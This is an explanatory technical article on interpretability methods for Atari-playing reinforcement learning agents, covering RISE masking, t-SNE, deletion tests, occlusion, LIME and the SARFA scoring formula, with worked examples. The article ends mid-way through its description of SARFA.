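# RISE, t-SNE and deletion tests for explaining game-playing reinforcement learning agents

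## Game-playing agents and explanation from the outside

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action in an environment, receives a numerical reward, which may be zero or negative, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Such agents play many video games better than people do, but they output only joystick moves, without reasons. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to recover those reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers in the field.

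RISE, t-SNE and deletion tests can all be applied to a trained agent without changing its network. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides random parts of the screen and scores each region's importance by how the agent's output changes. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) plots game states so that those the network represents similarly appear close together. A deletion test removes the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important and measures how far the agent's output or game score drops.

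The usual testing ground is the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as a major step because the network learned joystick actions directly from the pixels, without hand-crafted features. By 2020 a later system had succeeded at 57 Atari games, so the harder problem now is explaining how agents play them. The DQN remains a common subject for this work because many later agents build on it.

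### One Breakout frame through the network

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in the air, and the ball knocks bricks out of a wall at the top. The player loses one of five lives when the ball gets past the paddle. *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Helmboldt, 2022), a master's thesis on a Breakout agent, lists four actions: do nothing, fire (to launch a new ball), move left and move right.

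The console produces 60 frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels in colour. Mnih and colleagues converted the frames to greyscale, shrank them and cropped them to a square of 84 by 84 pixels that roughly covers the playing area. Because a single picture does not show whether the ball is rising or falling, they gave the network the last four pictures together, a frame stack of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The agent picks an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, which makes fifteen decisions a second. For Space Invaders they used every third frame instead, because the blinking lasers vanished from the input at an interval of four. Any explanation of the agent has to start from this input, which can differ considerably from the picture on the television.

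In the 2013 version of the network, the first layer then slides 16 small filters across the frame stack, and the second slides 32 more across the results. Each of the 256 units in the third layer combines everything the second layer produced into one number, its activation for that input. In the same pass, the last layer turns the 256 activations into one number for every action, which makes four for Breakout.

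Each of the four numbers is a Q-value: the agent's estimate of the discounted future reward if it takes that action now and follows its usual rule afterwards. "Discounted" means that later rewards count for less. If r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it and so on, the sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a brick that falls 100 decisions from now counts for about 0.37 of a brick that falls at once.

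During training, the network's target for an action is the reward that followed plus γ times its own estimate of the highest Q-value in the next state, so it learns without being shown the right move. Mnih and colleagues also set every positive reward to 1 during training so that the same settings would work across games. In Breakout, a brick in the top rows earns more points than one at the bottom, but both give the agent the same reward. Its Q-values therefore estimate a discounted count of rewards rather than the score on the screen.

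A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. A trained DQN's policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. When Mnih and colleagues tested their agent, it chose a random move 5% of the time and averaged 168 points on Breakout, compared with 31 for an expert human player.

### How good the state is, and how much the move matters

A Q-value mixes two things. One is how well the game stands, and the other is how much better or worse this particular move is than the alternatives. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that estimates the two separately, and their definitions serve for any agent of this type. The state value V(s) is the average of the Q-values in state s, with each action weighted by how often the policy takes it. The advantage is the difference:

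A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the ball is falling to the left of the paddle, the network might output the invented Q-values below. The policy always takes the best action, so the state value is the highest Q-value, 5.0. The best action therefore has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage. Wang and colleagues found training more stable when they subtracted the mean of the advantages, which shifts them all by a constant and doesn't change their ranking. The last column similarly subtracts the mean Q-value, 4.2, from each Q-value.

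| Action | Q-value | Q-value minus state value (5.0) | Q-value minus mean (4.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Fire | 4.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Left | 5.0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Right | 3.6 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

A moment later the paddle has returned the ball, which is now among the bricks, and the Q-values might be 7.0, 7.0, 7.1 and 6.9. The state is worth more than before, but the choice of move hardly matters. The agent still moves left because "left" still has the highest Q-value, but explaining that move would mean explaining a difference of 0.1.

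### Explaining one move or the whole strategy

Attribution assigns each part of an input a number for its contribution to an output. If the input is an image, drawing these numbers over it as a heat map produces a saliency map. Wang and colleagues drew such maps for the driving game Enduro. Their network's state value depended on the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. Its action advantages depended on very little of the image until a car was directly in front.

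A saliency map of this sort is a local explanation, meaning that it concerns one decision in one state, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. Strategy summaries are global explanations, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes them as demonstrations of an agent's behaviour in carefully selected states. Saulières adds an intermediate level, the explanation of a particular sequence of moves.

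RISE is a local method. t-SNE is global because it maps thousands of states at once, but it does not explain any single move. Deletion tests can be local or global, since they can measure the drop in a Q-value on one frame or the drop in score over whole games.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critical study of saliency maps for agents, points out that researchers often use the maps to judge an agent's behaviour over many frames, whereas with image classifiers they ask about the pixels of one picture. Each map describes only one frame, so a claim about the agent's strategy needs further evidence, even when there are many maps.

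### What the investigator can get at

Model-agnosticism and black-box access are different properties, though they often go together. A method is model-agnostic if it runs on any kind of model, because nothing in it depends on the architecture. Black-box access means that an investigator can feed in inputs and read outputs but cannot see weights, gradients or hidden activations. Writers on the subject often treat the two as one property. Saulières defines model-agnostic methods as those that treat the agent as a black box. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2022), which compares five methods on four games, likewise attributes the model-agnosticism of perturbation methods (methods that alter the input and observe the output) to their use of inputs and outputs alone.

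t-SNE shows the difference. The algorithm accepts any list of vectors, whatever kind of network they come from. But the vectors that make its picture a picture of the agent are hidden activations, and an investigator with black-box access cannot get them. One could run t-SNE on the raw frames instead. It would then sort screens by their looks, and the network would not enter into it. There are cases the other way round, too. Computing an advantage from four Q-values takes nothing beyond the outputs, yet it works only on agents that output Q-values.

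It helps to list the levels of access in order.

- Outputs only. The investigator can submit any frame stack, including a doctored one, and read the Q-values. RISE needs this much. So does deletion, which also needs a saliency map to rank the pixels and, if the measure is the game score, a running copy of the game. An agent that reveals only its chosen action makes both methods coarser, since each query then yields a yes or a no in place of a number.
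- Activations. The investigator can also record what the hidden units do on each input. t-SNE needs this for the maps that matter here. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, describes another use: a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept, such as the number of rooks left on a chessboard, off the activations.
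- Weights and gradients. The investigator has the whole network and can compute how a tiny change in each pixel would change an output. Gradient-based saliency maps, including those of Wang and colleagues, need this. RISE, t-SNE and deletion do not.

Someone who can only watch recordings of the agent's games has less access than any of these levels provides. They cannot use RISE or deletion tests, because both require showing the agent frames that never occurred.

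### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) repeats a simple example from work on image classifiers. A classifier outputs +1 if a picture contains a robin and −1 if it does not. Removing the robin should change the output, but removing some other part of the picture should not. Nobody can point to the pixels in a Breakout frame that should matter for the action "left" as confidently as anyone can point to the robin.

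A move is hard to explain partly because it belongs to a sequence. Going left may be a good move only because the ball will open a gap in the wall many bounces later, and neither the gap nor the reward is on the screen yet. Mnih and colleagues note that thousands of time steps can separate an action from its reward, whereas a classifier in training gets the right answer with each input. A DQN has no memory beyond its frame stack, so anything that distinguishes one decision from the next must be in the stack's 28,224 numbers. The network assigns them a high value because of its training history, which masking a frame cannot recover. The agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied, by contrast, have a memory, so their decisions can depend on something that is no longer on the screen.

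Mistakes also compound in a game. A classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph, but when an agent misses the ball, every frame that follows changes. This matters for any test that alters the frames and then counts points.

Unlike class probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, Q-values have no fixed scale. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* reports that a single Pac-Man agent gave values around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. Hiding part of a Breakout screen might also lower all four Q-values by the same large amount, leaving the agent's move unchanged. Whether the hidden part was important then depends on whether one is explaining the state value or the choice of action.

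### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

A game has no labelled object, like the robin in a photograph, to check a saliency map against, so people may accept a map because it looks sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against this. Its definitions of plausibility and faithfulness were written for language software but apply unchanged to game-playing agents. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Helmboldt calls faithfulness "correctness", and others call it "fidelity". A map that highlights the ball and the paddle is plausible because human players look there, but it is faithful only if the network's output depends on those pixels.

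Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation that helps its users may still be unfaithful. They imagine a system that marks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though none of the explanations would be faithful.

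A heat map can be tested, however. If the parts of the input it highlights matter most, erasing them should change the decision, and the deletion test checks this for images. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part contributes independently of the others, an assumption they decline to endorse. Breakout gives good reason to doubt it, since the distance between ball and paddle should often matter most there, and erasing either one destroys that distance. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be faithful on every input, and would rather ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs. That standard is sensible for the three techniques here, since each is used to answer a different question.

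| Technique | Question it answers | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Which regions of this frame does a given output depend on? | Outputs for many masked copies of the frame | A saliency map for one output on one frame |
| t-SNE | Which game states does the network represent in similar ways? | Hidden activations for many states | A flat map with one point per state |
| Deletion | Does the output depend on the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest? | A saliency map and outputs for altered frames; a running game if the measure is the score | A curve of output or score against the share of pixels removed |

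## How RISE measures importance with random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) developed RISE for image classifiers. In one of their examples, a classifier detected both sheep and a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. An older method finds such regions by covering one patch of the picture at a time and observing the output. RISE covers many patches at once in random combinations, repeats this several thousand times, and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible.

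### From an average to a weighted sum of masks

Let I be the image and f(I) the output under study. A mask M is a grid of ones and zeros as large as the image. Multiplying the image by the mask, written I ⊙ M, keeps the pixels where the mask is 1 and turns the others black. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel λ as the expected output given that the pixel is visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

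The expectation is a sum over every possible mask m, each weighted by its probability given that λ is visible:

S(λ) = Σ f(I ⊙ m) · P[M = m | M(λ) = 1]

That conditional probability equals P[M = m and M(λ) = 1] divided by P[M(λ) = 1]. The numerator is P[M = m] if the mask shows the pixel and 0 if it hides it, which is the same as m(λ) · P[M = m]. The denominator is the probability p that a pixel is visible. Substituting both gives

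S(λ) = (1/p) Σ f(I ⊙ m) · m(λ) · P[M = m]

In this form, the saliency map is a weighted sum of the masks, where each mask's weight is the network's output on the corresponding masked input. Each query to the network therefore contributes to every pixel's score.

Nobody can compute the full sum, since even a 7 by 7 grid of cells allows 2⁴⁹ masks, about 563 trillion. RISE estimates it by the Monte Carlo method, which means drawing N masks at random and averaging over those:

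S(λ) ≈ (1/(pN)) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shows that if a network's output is just a weighted sum of the pixels, RISE returns each pixel's weight times its brightness, apart from a constant factor and a constant offset. For real networks, which are not linear, RISE's score averages a pixel's effect over many different surroundings.

### Why the masks are coarse, smooth and shifted

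The obvious way to draw a mask is to toss a coin for each pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons against it. Slight changes to individual pixels can swing a network's output sharply, so a speckled mask may measure the network's sensitivity to speckle. The number of possible masks is also enormous (2⁷⁰⁵⁶ for an 84 by 84 frame), and a larger space of masks takes more samples to cover. They generate masks in three steps instead:

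1. Draw a small grid of ones and zeros, where each cell is 1 with probability p. This keeps the number of combinations down and hides whole patches.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fades gradually from one cell to the next. The masked picture then has no sharp edges for the network to react to, and the final map is smooth.
3. Cut out a window the size of the image at a random offset of up to one cell in each direction. Without this shift, the cell boundaries would fall in the same places in every mask.

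For an 84 by 84 Atari frame and a 7 by 7 grid, each cell is 12 pixels wide. The enlarged mask measures 96 by 96, and the window moves by up to 12 pixels across and down.

Interpolation makes the definition slightly inexact because mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A mask that dims a pixel to 30% of its brightness has a weight of 0.3 in that pixel's score. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the score is the mean output with the pixel visible only if one ignores the enlargement step. The coarse grid also limits the detail. Breakout's ball is only a few pixels across, so it shares its score with the empty space around it.

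### Replacing the class probability with a Q-value

To explain an agent, *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* puts a Q-value in the place of the class probability:

S(λ) = (1/(pN)) Σᵢ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here I is the frame stack and q is the Q-value of the action the agent chose on the unmasked stack. This action stays fixed even if the agent would choose differently on a masked frame. The same masked frames also yield a map for each of the other actions without further queries.

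Masks turn pixels black, which is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so a mask tends to delete objects, whereas in a photograph it leaves a dark patch. Masking the ball in Breakout, for example, produces a frame with no ball. But a mask does not change areas that are already black. An agent might well depend on a gap in the brick wall, and RISE can only detect this through the surrounding bricks, which the mask hides along with the gap.

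The agent's input also differs from a photograph in having four frames instead of one. Helmboldt ran RISE on a Breakout agent with 8,000 masks and p = 0.5, and multiplied all four frames by the same mask, reasoning that the picture changes only marginally from one frame to the next. But the agent gets the ball's direction from those small changes. A mask over the ball's path removes both its current position and its direction, and the resulting map has one score for both. The map could therefore show the same bright patch for an agent that tracks the ball's position and one that tracks its direction.

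Masking each frame separately would distinguish the frames, but it would take more masks to estimate the scores as accurately, because a 7 by 7 grid on each of four frames has 196 cells instead of 49. Helmboldt made the same calculation for LIME, a related method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs for masked images, and decided against separate masks because the computing time was already high.

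### Two different agents with the same map

RISE gives each region one number, which loses information about how regions work together. For example, a screen might have three cells, a, b and c. Each cell is visible with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and c is irrelevant.

Suppose an agent outputs 1 if it can see cell a or cell b, and 0 otherwise. For example, it might judge how far the game has progressed from either the score display or the remaining bricks. The output is always 1 when a is visible, so a scores 1, and so does b. A third cell, c, has no effect on the output but still scores 0.75, because when c is visible, the random mask also leaves at least one of a and b visible in three cases out of four.

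A second agent outputs 1 only when a and b are both visible. For example, it might need to see both the ball and the paddle to work out the distance between them. When a is visible, b is also visible half the time, so a scores 0.5, and b scores 0.5 for the same reason. Cell c scores 0.25 because a and b are both visible in one case out of four.

Implementations usually rescale a map before drawing it, so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Cell a's score becomes (1 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 1 for the first agent and (0.5 − 0.25) / (0.5 − 0.25) = 1 for the second. Cell c's score becomes 0 for both.

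| Cell | RISE score, "a or b" | RISE score, "a and b" | Either map, rescaled | Drop when only this cell is hidden, "a or b" | Drop when only this cell is hidden, "a and b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents' rescaled maps are identical, but hiding *a* has no effect on the first agent and reduces the second agent's output to zero. A person looking at the map could not predict which would happen.

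Covering one cell at a time does distinguish the two agents, as the last two columns show, but under "or" it gives both a and b a score of zero, because the agent needs only one of them. The only two cells that matter then look as irrelevant as c. RISE avoids this mistake because some of its masks hide a and b together. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a remaining weakness of masking methods in general, which usually reduce their results to one score per region.

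### How the visibility probability shifts the emphasis

In the example, the irrelevant cell scored 0.75 for one agent and 0.25 for the other, so a raw RISE score has no fixed zero. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, found the same on road signs. The scores in one sign's map ran from 0.016 to 0.023, and those in another's from 0.375 to 0.550, which left no common threshold for calling a pixel important. They replaced the RISE score with a difference:

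D(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ] − E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 0 ]

This score is the average output when the pixel is visible minus the average output when it is hidden. A pixel that never affects the output provably scores exactly zero. A negative score means that showing the pixel lowers the output on average. For example, the area around the necktie scored negative in a photograph that the classifier labelled "suit".

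In code, the change only replaces the factor m(λ)/p in the sum with (m(λ) − p) / (p(1 − p)). The overall mean output is p times the "visible" average plus (1 − p) times the "hidden" average, so the RISE score equals that mean plus (1 − p) · D(λ). Because the mean and p are the same for every pixel, both scores rank the pixels in the same order. The xaitk-saliency library, documented in *RISEStack*, uses this debiased form by default.

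The difference also shows the effect of p. Under "a or b", the output is always 1 when a is visible. When a is hidden, the output is 1 only if b is visible, which has probability p, so the difference is 1 − p. Under "a and b", the output is 1 with probability p when a is visible and never when a is hidden, so the difference is p.

| Probability that a cell is visible | Visible minus hidden, "a or b" | Visible minus hidden, "a and b" |
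|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

RISE emphasises evidence that is sufficient by itself when the masks hide most of the screen, and evidence that the agent needs in combination when they hide little. As p approaches 1, RISE becomes equivalent to covering one cell at a time, and under "or" the scores of a and b fall to zero. At the usual setting of 0.5, the two agents cannot be told apart even before rescaling. Running RISE at both 0.1 and 0.9 and comparing the unscaled differences would separate them, although frames with nine-tenths of the screen blacked out are unlike anything the agent saw in training.

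Petsiuk and colleagues used p = 0.5 throughout and did not test alternatives. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* tested p from 0.1 to 0.9, grids from 4 to 24 cells across and 500 to 3,000 masks. It ranked the settings by restoring pixels to an obscured frame in order of importance and measuring how quickly the agent's output recovered. The four best settings had p between 0.7 and 0.9, and the best of all used p = 0.8, an 11 by 11 grid and 3,000 masks. Its main experiments used p = 0.5, an 8 by 8 grid and 1,000 masks, the best setting that took less than three seconds per map.

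*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* defines p inconsistently. In the formula, p is the probability that a cell is visible, but in the description of the parameter search, it is the probability that a pixel is occluded. The best masks left 80% of the screen in view if the formula is right, but 20% if the description is right, which would reverse the emphasis between "or" and "and". Anyone reusing the winning setting would need to check the code first.

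### Noise from a limited number of masks

Suppose the output is the same number c for every masked frame, so that nothing on the screen matters. Every cell should then score c. In a sample of N masks, however, chance leaves some cells visible slightly more often than others, and their estimated scores come out higher. For binary masks, the standard error of each cell's score is

c · √((1 − p) / (pN))

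With p = 0.5 and N = 8,000, this error is about 0.011c. It therefore stays near 0.01 or below for a class probability, but for the Pac-Man agent's Q-value of 50 it is 0.56 per cell, or about 1.6 with 1,000 masks.

Differences between actions are often much smaller than that. In the invented Breakout state with Q-values between 6.9 and 7.1, the best action led by 0.1, and the error with 8,000 masks would be about 0.08. An error that large could easily hide a region that matters only to the choice between two moves. Using the same masks for every action helps, because the noise then falls on the same cells in each map, and subtracting one map from another largely cancels it. Interpolated masks are somewhat less noisy than binary ones because each pixel's value averages neighbouring cells, but their error still grows in proportion to c.

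Rescaling can make the noise look meaningful. Helmboldt's implementation, like many others, stretches each map to a fixed range before colouring it. Even an agent with a constant output would get a map with bright and dark patches, all due to chance.

Subtracting the mean output over all N masks from each output before weighting the masks reduces the error in the importance scores. A constant output then gives every cell a score of exactly zero. If the output varies, the remaining error for an irrelevant cell depends on the spread of the outputs rather than their level. For Q-values with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, this error falls from about 0.56 to about 0.06. Subtracting the mean lowers every cell's expected score by almost the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

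The formula of Hatakeyama and colleagues does not by itself remove the effect of a constant output. Their proof concerns the average over all possible masks, but their sampling formula uses the intended probability p, and the share of sampled masks that show a given cell differs slightly from p. A large constant output therefore still leaves noise around zero. CorrRISE, which *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) introduced for comparing faces, does remove this effect. It scores each pixel by the correlation between its mask values and the outputs, and computing a correlation subtracts both means.

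Some noise remains because the output also responds to the other cells each mask hides. Halving the error takes four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues show maps in which RISE found the important object but also highlighted parts of the background, which they attribute partly to the limited number of masks. They chose that number by trial, using 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another.

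*GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather-forecasting networks, measured how repeatable RISE maps are. With 32 masks, maps from independent draws had an average correlation of about 0.06, so they were almost unrelated. With 1,024 masks, the correlation was about 0.68. The check covered only nine cases, and weather data differ from game frames, so these figures do not carry over to Atari. The same check is still worth running on any agent, because a patch that moves or disappears when RISE runs again with new masks is not evidence about the network.

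### Computing cost and newer versions

RISE runs the network once for each mask. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, a map with 3,000 masks took about five seconds on one graphics card. An agent that makes fifteen decisions a second makes 900 in a minute of play, and mapping all of them would take about 75 minutes.

The masks are independent, so a graphics card can process many at once. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* (2026) reports that RISE took 50.8 seconds per photograph when it processed masks one at a time and 4.2 seconds in batches of 100. Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's gradients, took about 0.1 seconds. An investigator with full access to the network can therefore get an explanation much faster with Grad-CAM than with RISE, which uses only the network's outputs.

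Researchers have tried to reduce the number of masks needed. *CB-RISE* (2024) stops drawing masks once the map stabilizes. It also blurs masked regions instead of blackening them as RISE does, because black patches can cause unexpected predictions. That problem is probably less serious in games with black backgrounds. HSIC attribution (2022) replaces the weighted average with a statistical measure of dependence between masks and outputs. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* describes this approach as more efficient.

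Despite these savings, the original method is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ran it with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, as a baseline for methods that use the network's internals. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that RISE typically needs thousands of masks, and recommends batching or stratified sampling, which spreads the masks more evenly across the possible patterns than purely random sampling does.

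In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, Meijer and Bos (2025) adapted RISE to explain why a network represents two inputs as similar or dissimilar. Instead of weighting every mask by its output, they kept only the masks with the highest and lowest outputs and subtracted the second group from the first. Using both groups averaged out more noise than using one. This method should suit Q-values because it depends only on the order of the outputs, so adding 50 to all of them would not change the result.

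*Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* introduces the Metropolis-Hastings Explainer, which draws its masks in sequence. Each new mask is a variation on the last one accepted, and the algorithm favours masks that keep the classifier's confidence close to its value on the whole image. The reasoning is that RISE gives the most weight to masks with high outputs and so concentrates on regions that raise the score, while a mask that reproduces the original confidence must also include regions that lower it.

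The sequence makes the method slow, at 61.5 seconds per image compared with 4.2 for RISE in batches. The experiments used photographs, and applying the method to agents would take some adjustment. It accepts a mask only if the confidence changes by less than a threshold, recommended to be 0.1. That tolerance is reasonable on a scale from 0 to 1, but for a Q-value of 50 it would reject nearly every mask.

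## Which of the agent's outputs a saliency map explains

In Wang and colleagues' saliency maps for Enduro, the score display influenced the state value, while the choice of action depended mainly on cars directly ahead. Explaining why the agent steers left therefore requires a different map from explaining why it expects to do well. A Q-value combines the value of the state with the merit of the action, so a RISE map of a Q-value mixes the two explanations.

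The state value can make up nearly all of a Q-value. After training on another Atari game, Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best Q-values, while the average state value was about 15. If masking a region shifts every Q-value by 1%, the best action's Q-value therefore changes by about 0.15, nearly four times the 0.04 change that would erase its lead.

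Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. In their example, a self-driving car follows road signs that give the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, it can turn left or right, and both routes are equally long. The direction on the sign explains why the car turns right, but not how far it drives, because turning left would make the journey no longer or shorter. The distance on the sign helps an observer predict the length of the journey, although the car ignores it when choosing where to turn. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier explanations of agents often conflate behaviour, outcomes and predictions. A Q-value is a prediction, so a saliency map of it explains the agent's estimate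 of its future reward.

### A ball, a score display and two actions

Suppose a screen contains a ball, a score display and a third cell that never matters. Let b be 1 if the ball is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let s do the same for the score display. An invented agent has two actions:

Q(left) = 10s + 2b

Q(right) = 10s

With everything visible, the Q-value is 12 for moving left and 10 for the other action, so the agent moves left. The ball determines this choice, since the two Q-values are equal when it is hidden. However, the score display accounts for most of the predicted reward.

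RISE now shows each cell with probability 0.5. When the ball is visible, the score display is also visible half the time, so the average of Q(left) is 10 × 0.5 + 2 = 7. When the score display is visible, the average is 10 + 2 × 0.5 = 11. The irrelevant cell gets the overall average, 6.

| Cell | RISE on Q(left) | RISE on Q(right) | RISE on Q(left) − Q(right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 7 | 5 | 2 |
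| Score display | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Irrelevant cell | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The map for Q(left), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives the score display 1 and the ball only 0.2. The map for the gap between the actions gives the ball 1 and the score display 0, the same as the irrelevant cell. Anyone who read the first map as an explanation of the move would conclude that the agent went left because of the score.

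The second map needs no extra queries because it equals the map for Q(left) minus the map for Q(right), as each row of the table shows.

With more than two actions, the investigator has to choose what to compare the move with. Subtracting the state value, as the strict definition of the advantage requires, fails for the best action. In the example, "left" is at least as good as "right" under every mask, so its advantage is always zero and the map is blank. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* subtracts the mean Q-value instead when it measures the choice of action. This avoids the blank map, but the mean includes actions the agent was never close to choosing. If hiding a region lowered the worst of four Q-values from 3.6 to 0 and left the others unchanged, the best action's lead over the mean would grow by 0.9, while its lead over the runner-up would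 stay the same. The lead over the runner-up is therefore the better target for someone who wants to know what decided the move.

The expected reward can also be split by type. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) used an agent with a separate Q-value for each type of reward, and drew saliency maps for each Q-value. It perturbed the input by changing an object's properties, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or a big object into a small one. These maps can show which objects affect the agent's estimate of one type of reward.

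### Hiding one region at a time

Every perturbation method combines a way of changing the frame with a way of measuring the agent's response. The two choices are largely independent, although authors usually publish them together.

Occlusion is the oldest of these methods. It slides a small square of one colour, such as black or grey, across the frame and records how far the output falls at each position:

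S = q(I) − q(I′)

where I′ is the frame with the square in place. In the example, hiding the ball lowers Q(left) by 2 and hiding the score display lowers it by 10. Occlusion of a Q-value therefore mostly explains the state value here, just as RISE does.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) hides whole objects instead of squares. It finds them by template matching, a computer-vision technique for recognising known objects in an image, and paints each one over with the background colour. An object is "good" if removing it lowers the Q-value and "bad" if removing it raises the Q-value. The amount of computation grows with the number of objects rather than the number of pixels. But an object that is bad for every action gets a strong score even if it doesn't affect the choice between them.

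Greydanus and colleagues replaced the solid patch with a blur, because a patch adds edges and colours that were not in the picture. Their method mixes the original frame I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" blurs the current frame around a chosen point and leaves the earlier frames unchanged. The mask M, which controls where the blur applies, is close to 1 at that point and fades out over a few pixels. The paper describes the effect as making the agent less certain of where an object is. Testing every fifth pixel across and down an 80 by 80 frame takes 256 queries, far fewer than RISE typically needs.

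Their agents are of the actor-critic type, in which one network has two kinds of output. The actor gives each action a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The critic estimates the state value. Greydanus and colleagues drew a separate map for each:

S(actor) = ½ Σₐ (change in the logit of action a)²

S(critic) = ½ (change in the state value)²

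This separates the two questions without any subtraction. However, the actor's map covers all the actions together. Squaring removes the sign, so a region that supports the chosen action looks the same as one that counts against it. A region that adds the same amount to every logit also gets a high score, even though it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

The problem is worse when the method is used on a DQN, where Q-values replace the logits. If a blur completely erased the score display in the example, both Q-values would fall by 10 and the saliency score would be ½(10² + 10²) = 100. Erasing the ball would give ½(2² + 0²) = 2, so the display would appear fifty times as important as the only object that affects the move.

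### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

LIME, like RISE, hides many regions at once. It divides the frame into superpixels, which are patches of similar-looking pixels, and deletes random combinations of them. It records the agent's output for each altered frame, then fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, that predicts the output from which superpixels are present. Altered frames closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each superpixel's weight in the fitted model is its importance score.

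Q(left) in the example is a linear formula, so LIME would recover its weights of 2 and 10 exactly. Applied to the gap between the actions' Q-values, it would find weights of 2 and 0. Real networks also compute nonlinear combinations, like the "a or b" and "a and b" agents in the previous section. If every altered frame counted equally, LIME would give both cells a weight of 0.5 for either agent. Counting frames close to the original more heavily lowers the weights for the "or" agent and raises them for the "and" agent, much as a high visibility probability does in RISE.

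LIME's superpixels follow the outlines of objects, so its maps can be sharper than those of RISE. The maps also depend on the segmentation algorithm. If the algorithm merges the ball with the background, both get the same score.

### SARFA and the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a method designed to explain only the action the agent chose. The paper illustrates the need for it with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen changes the value of every move, so earlier methods mark it as important, although it plays no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, so a method that sums the changes over all actions marks the pawn too.

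SARFA can be used with different perturbations. Puri and colleagues removed pieces in chess and Go, and blurred parts of the Atari frames using the method of Greydanus and colleagues. SARFA's contribution is its scoring formula, which has three steps.

1. Apply softmax to the Q-values and measure how far the share of the chosen action â falls when the state s becomes the altered state s′:

   P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

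   Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

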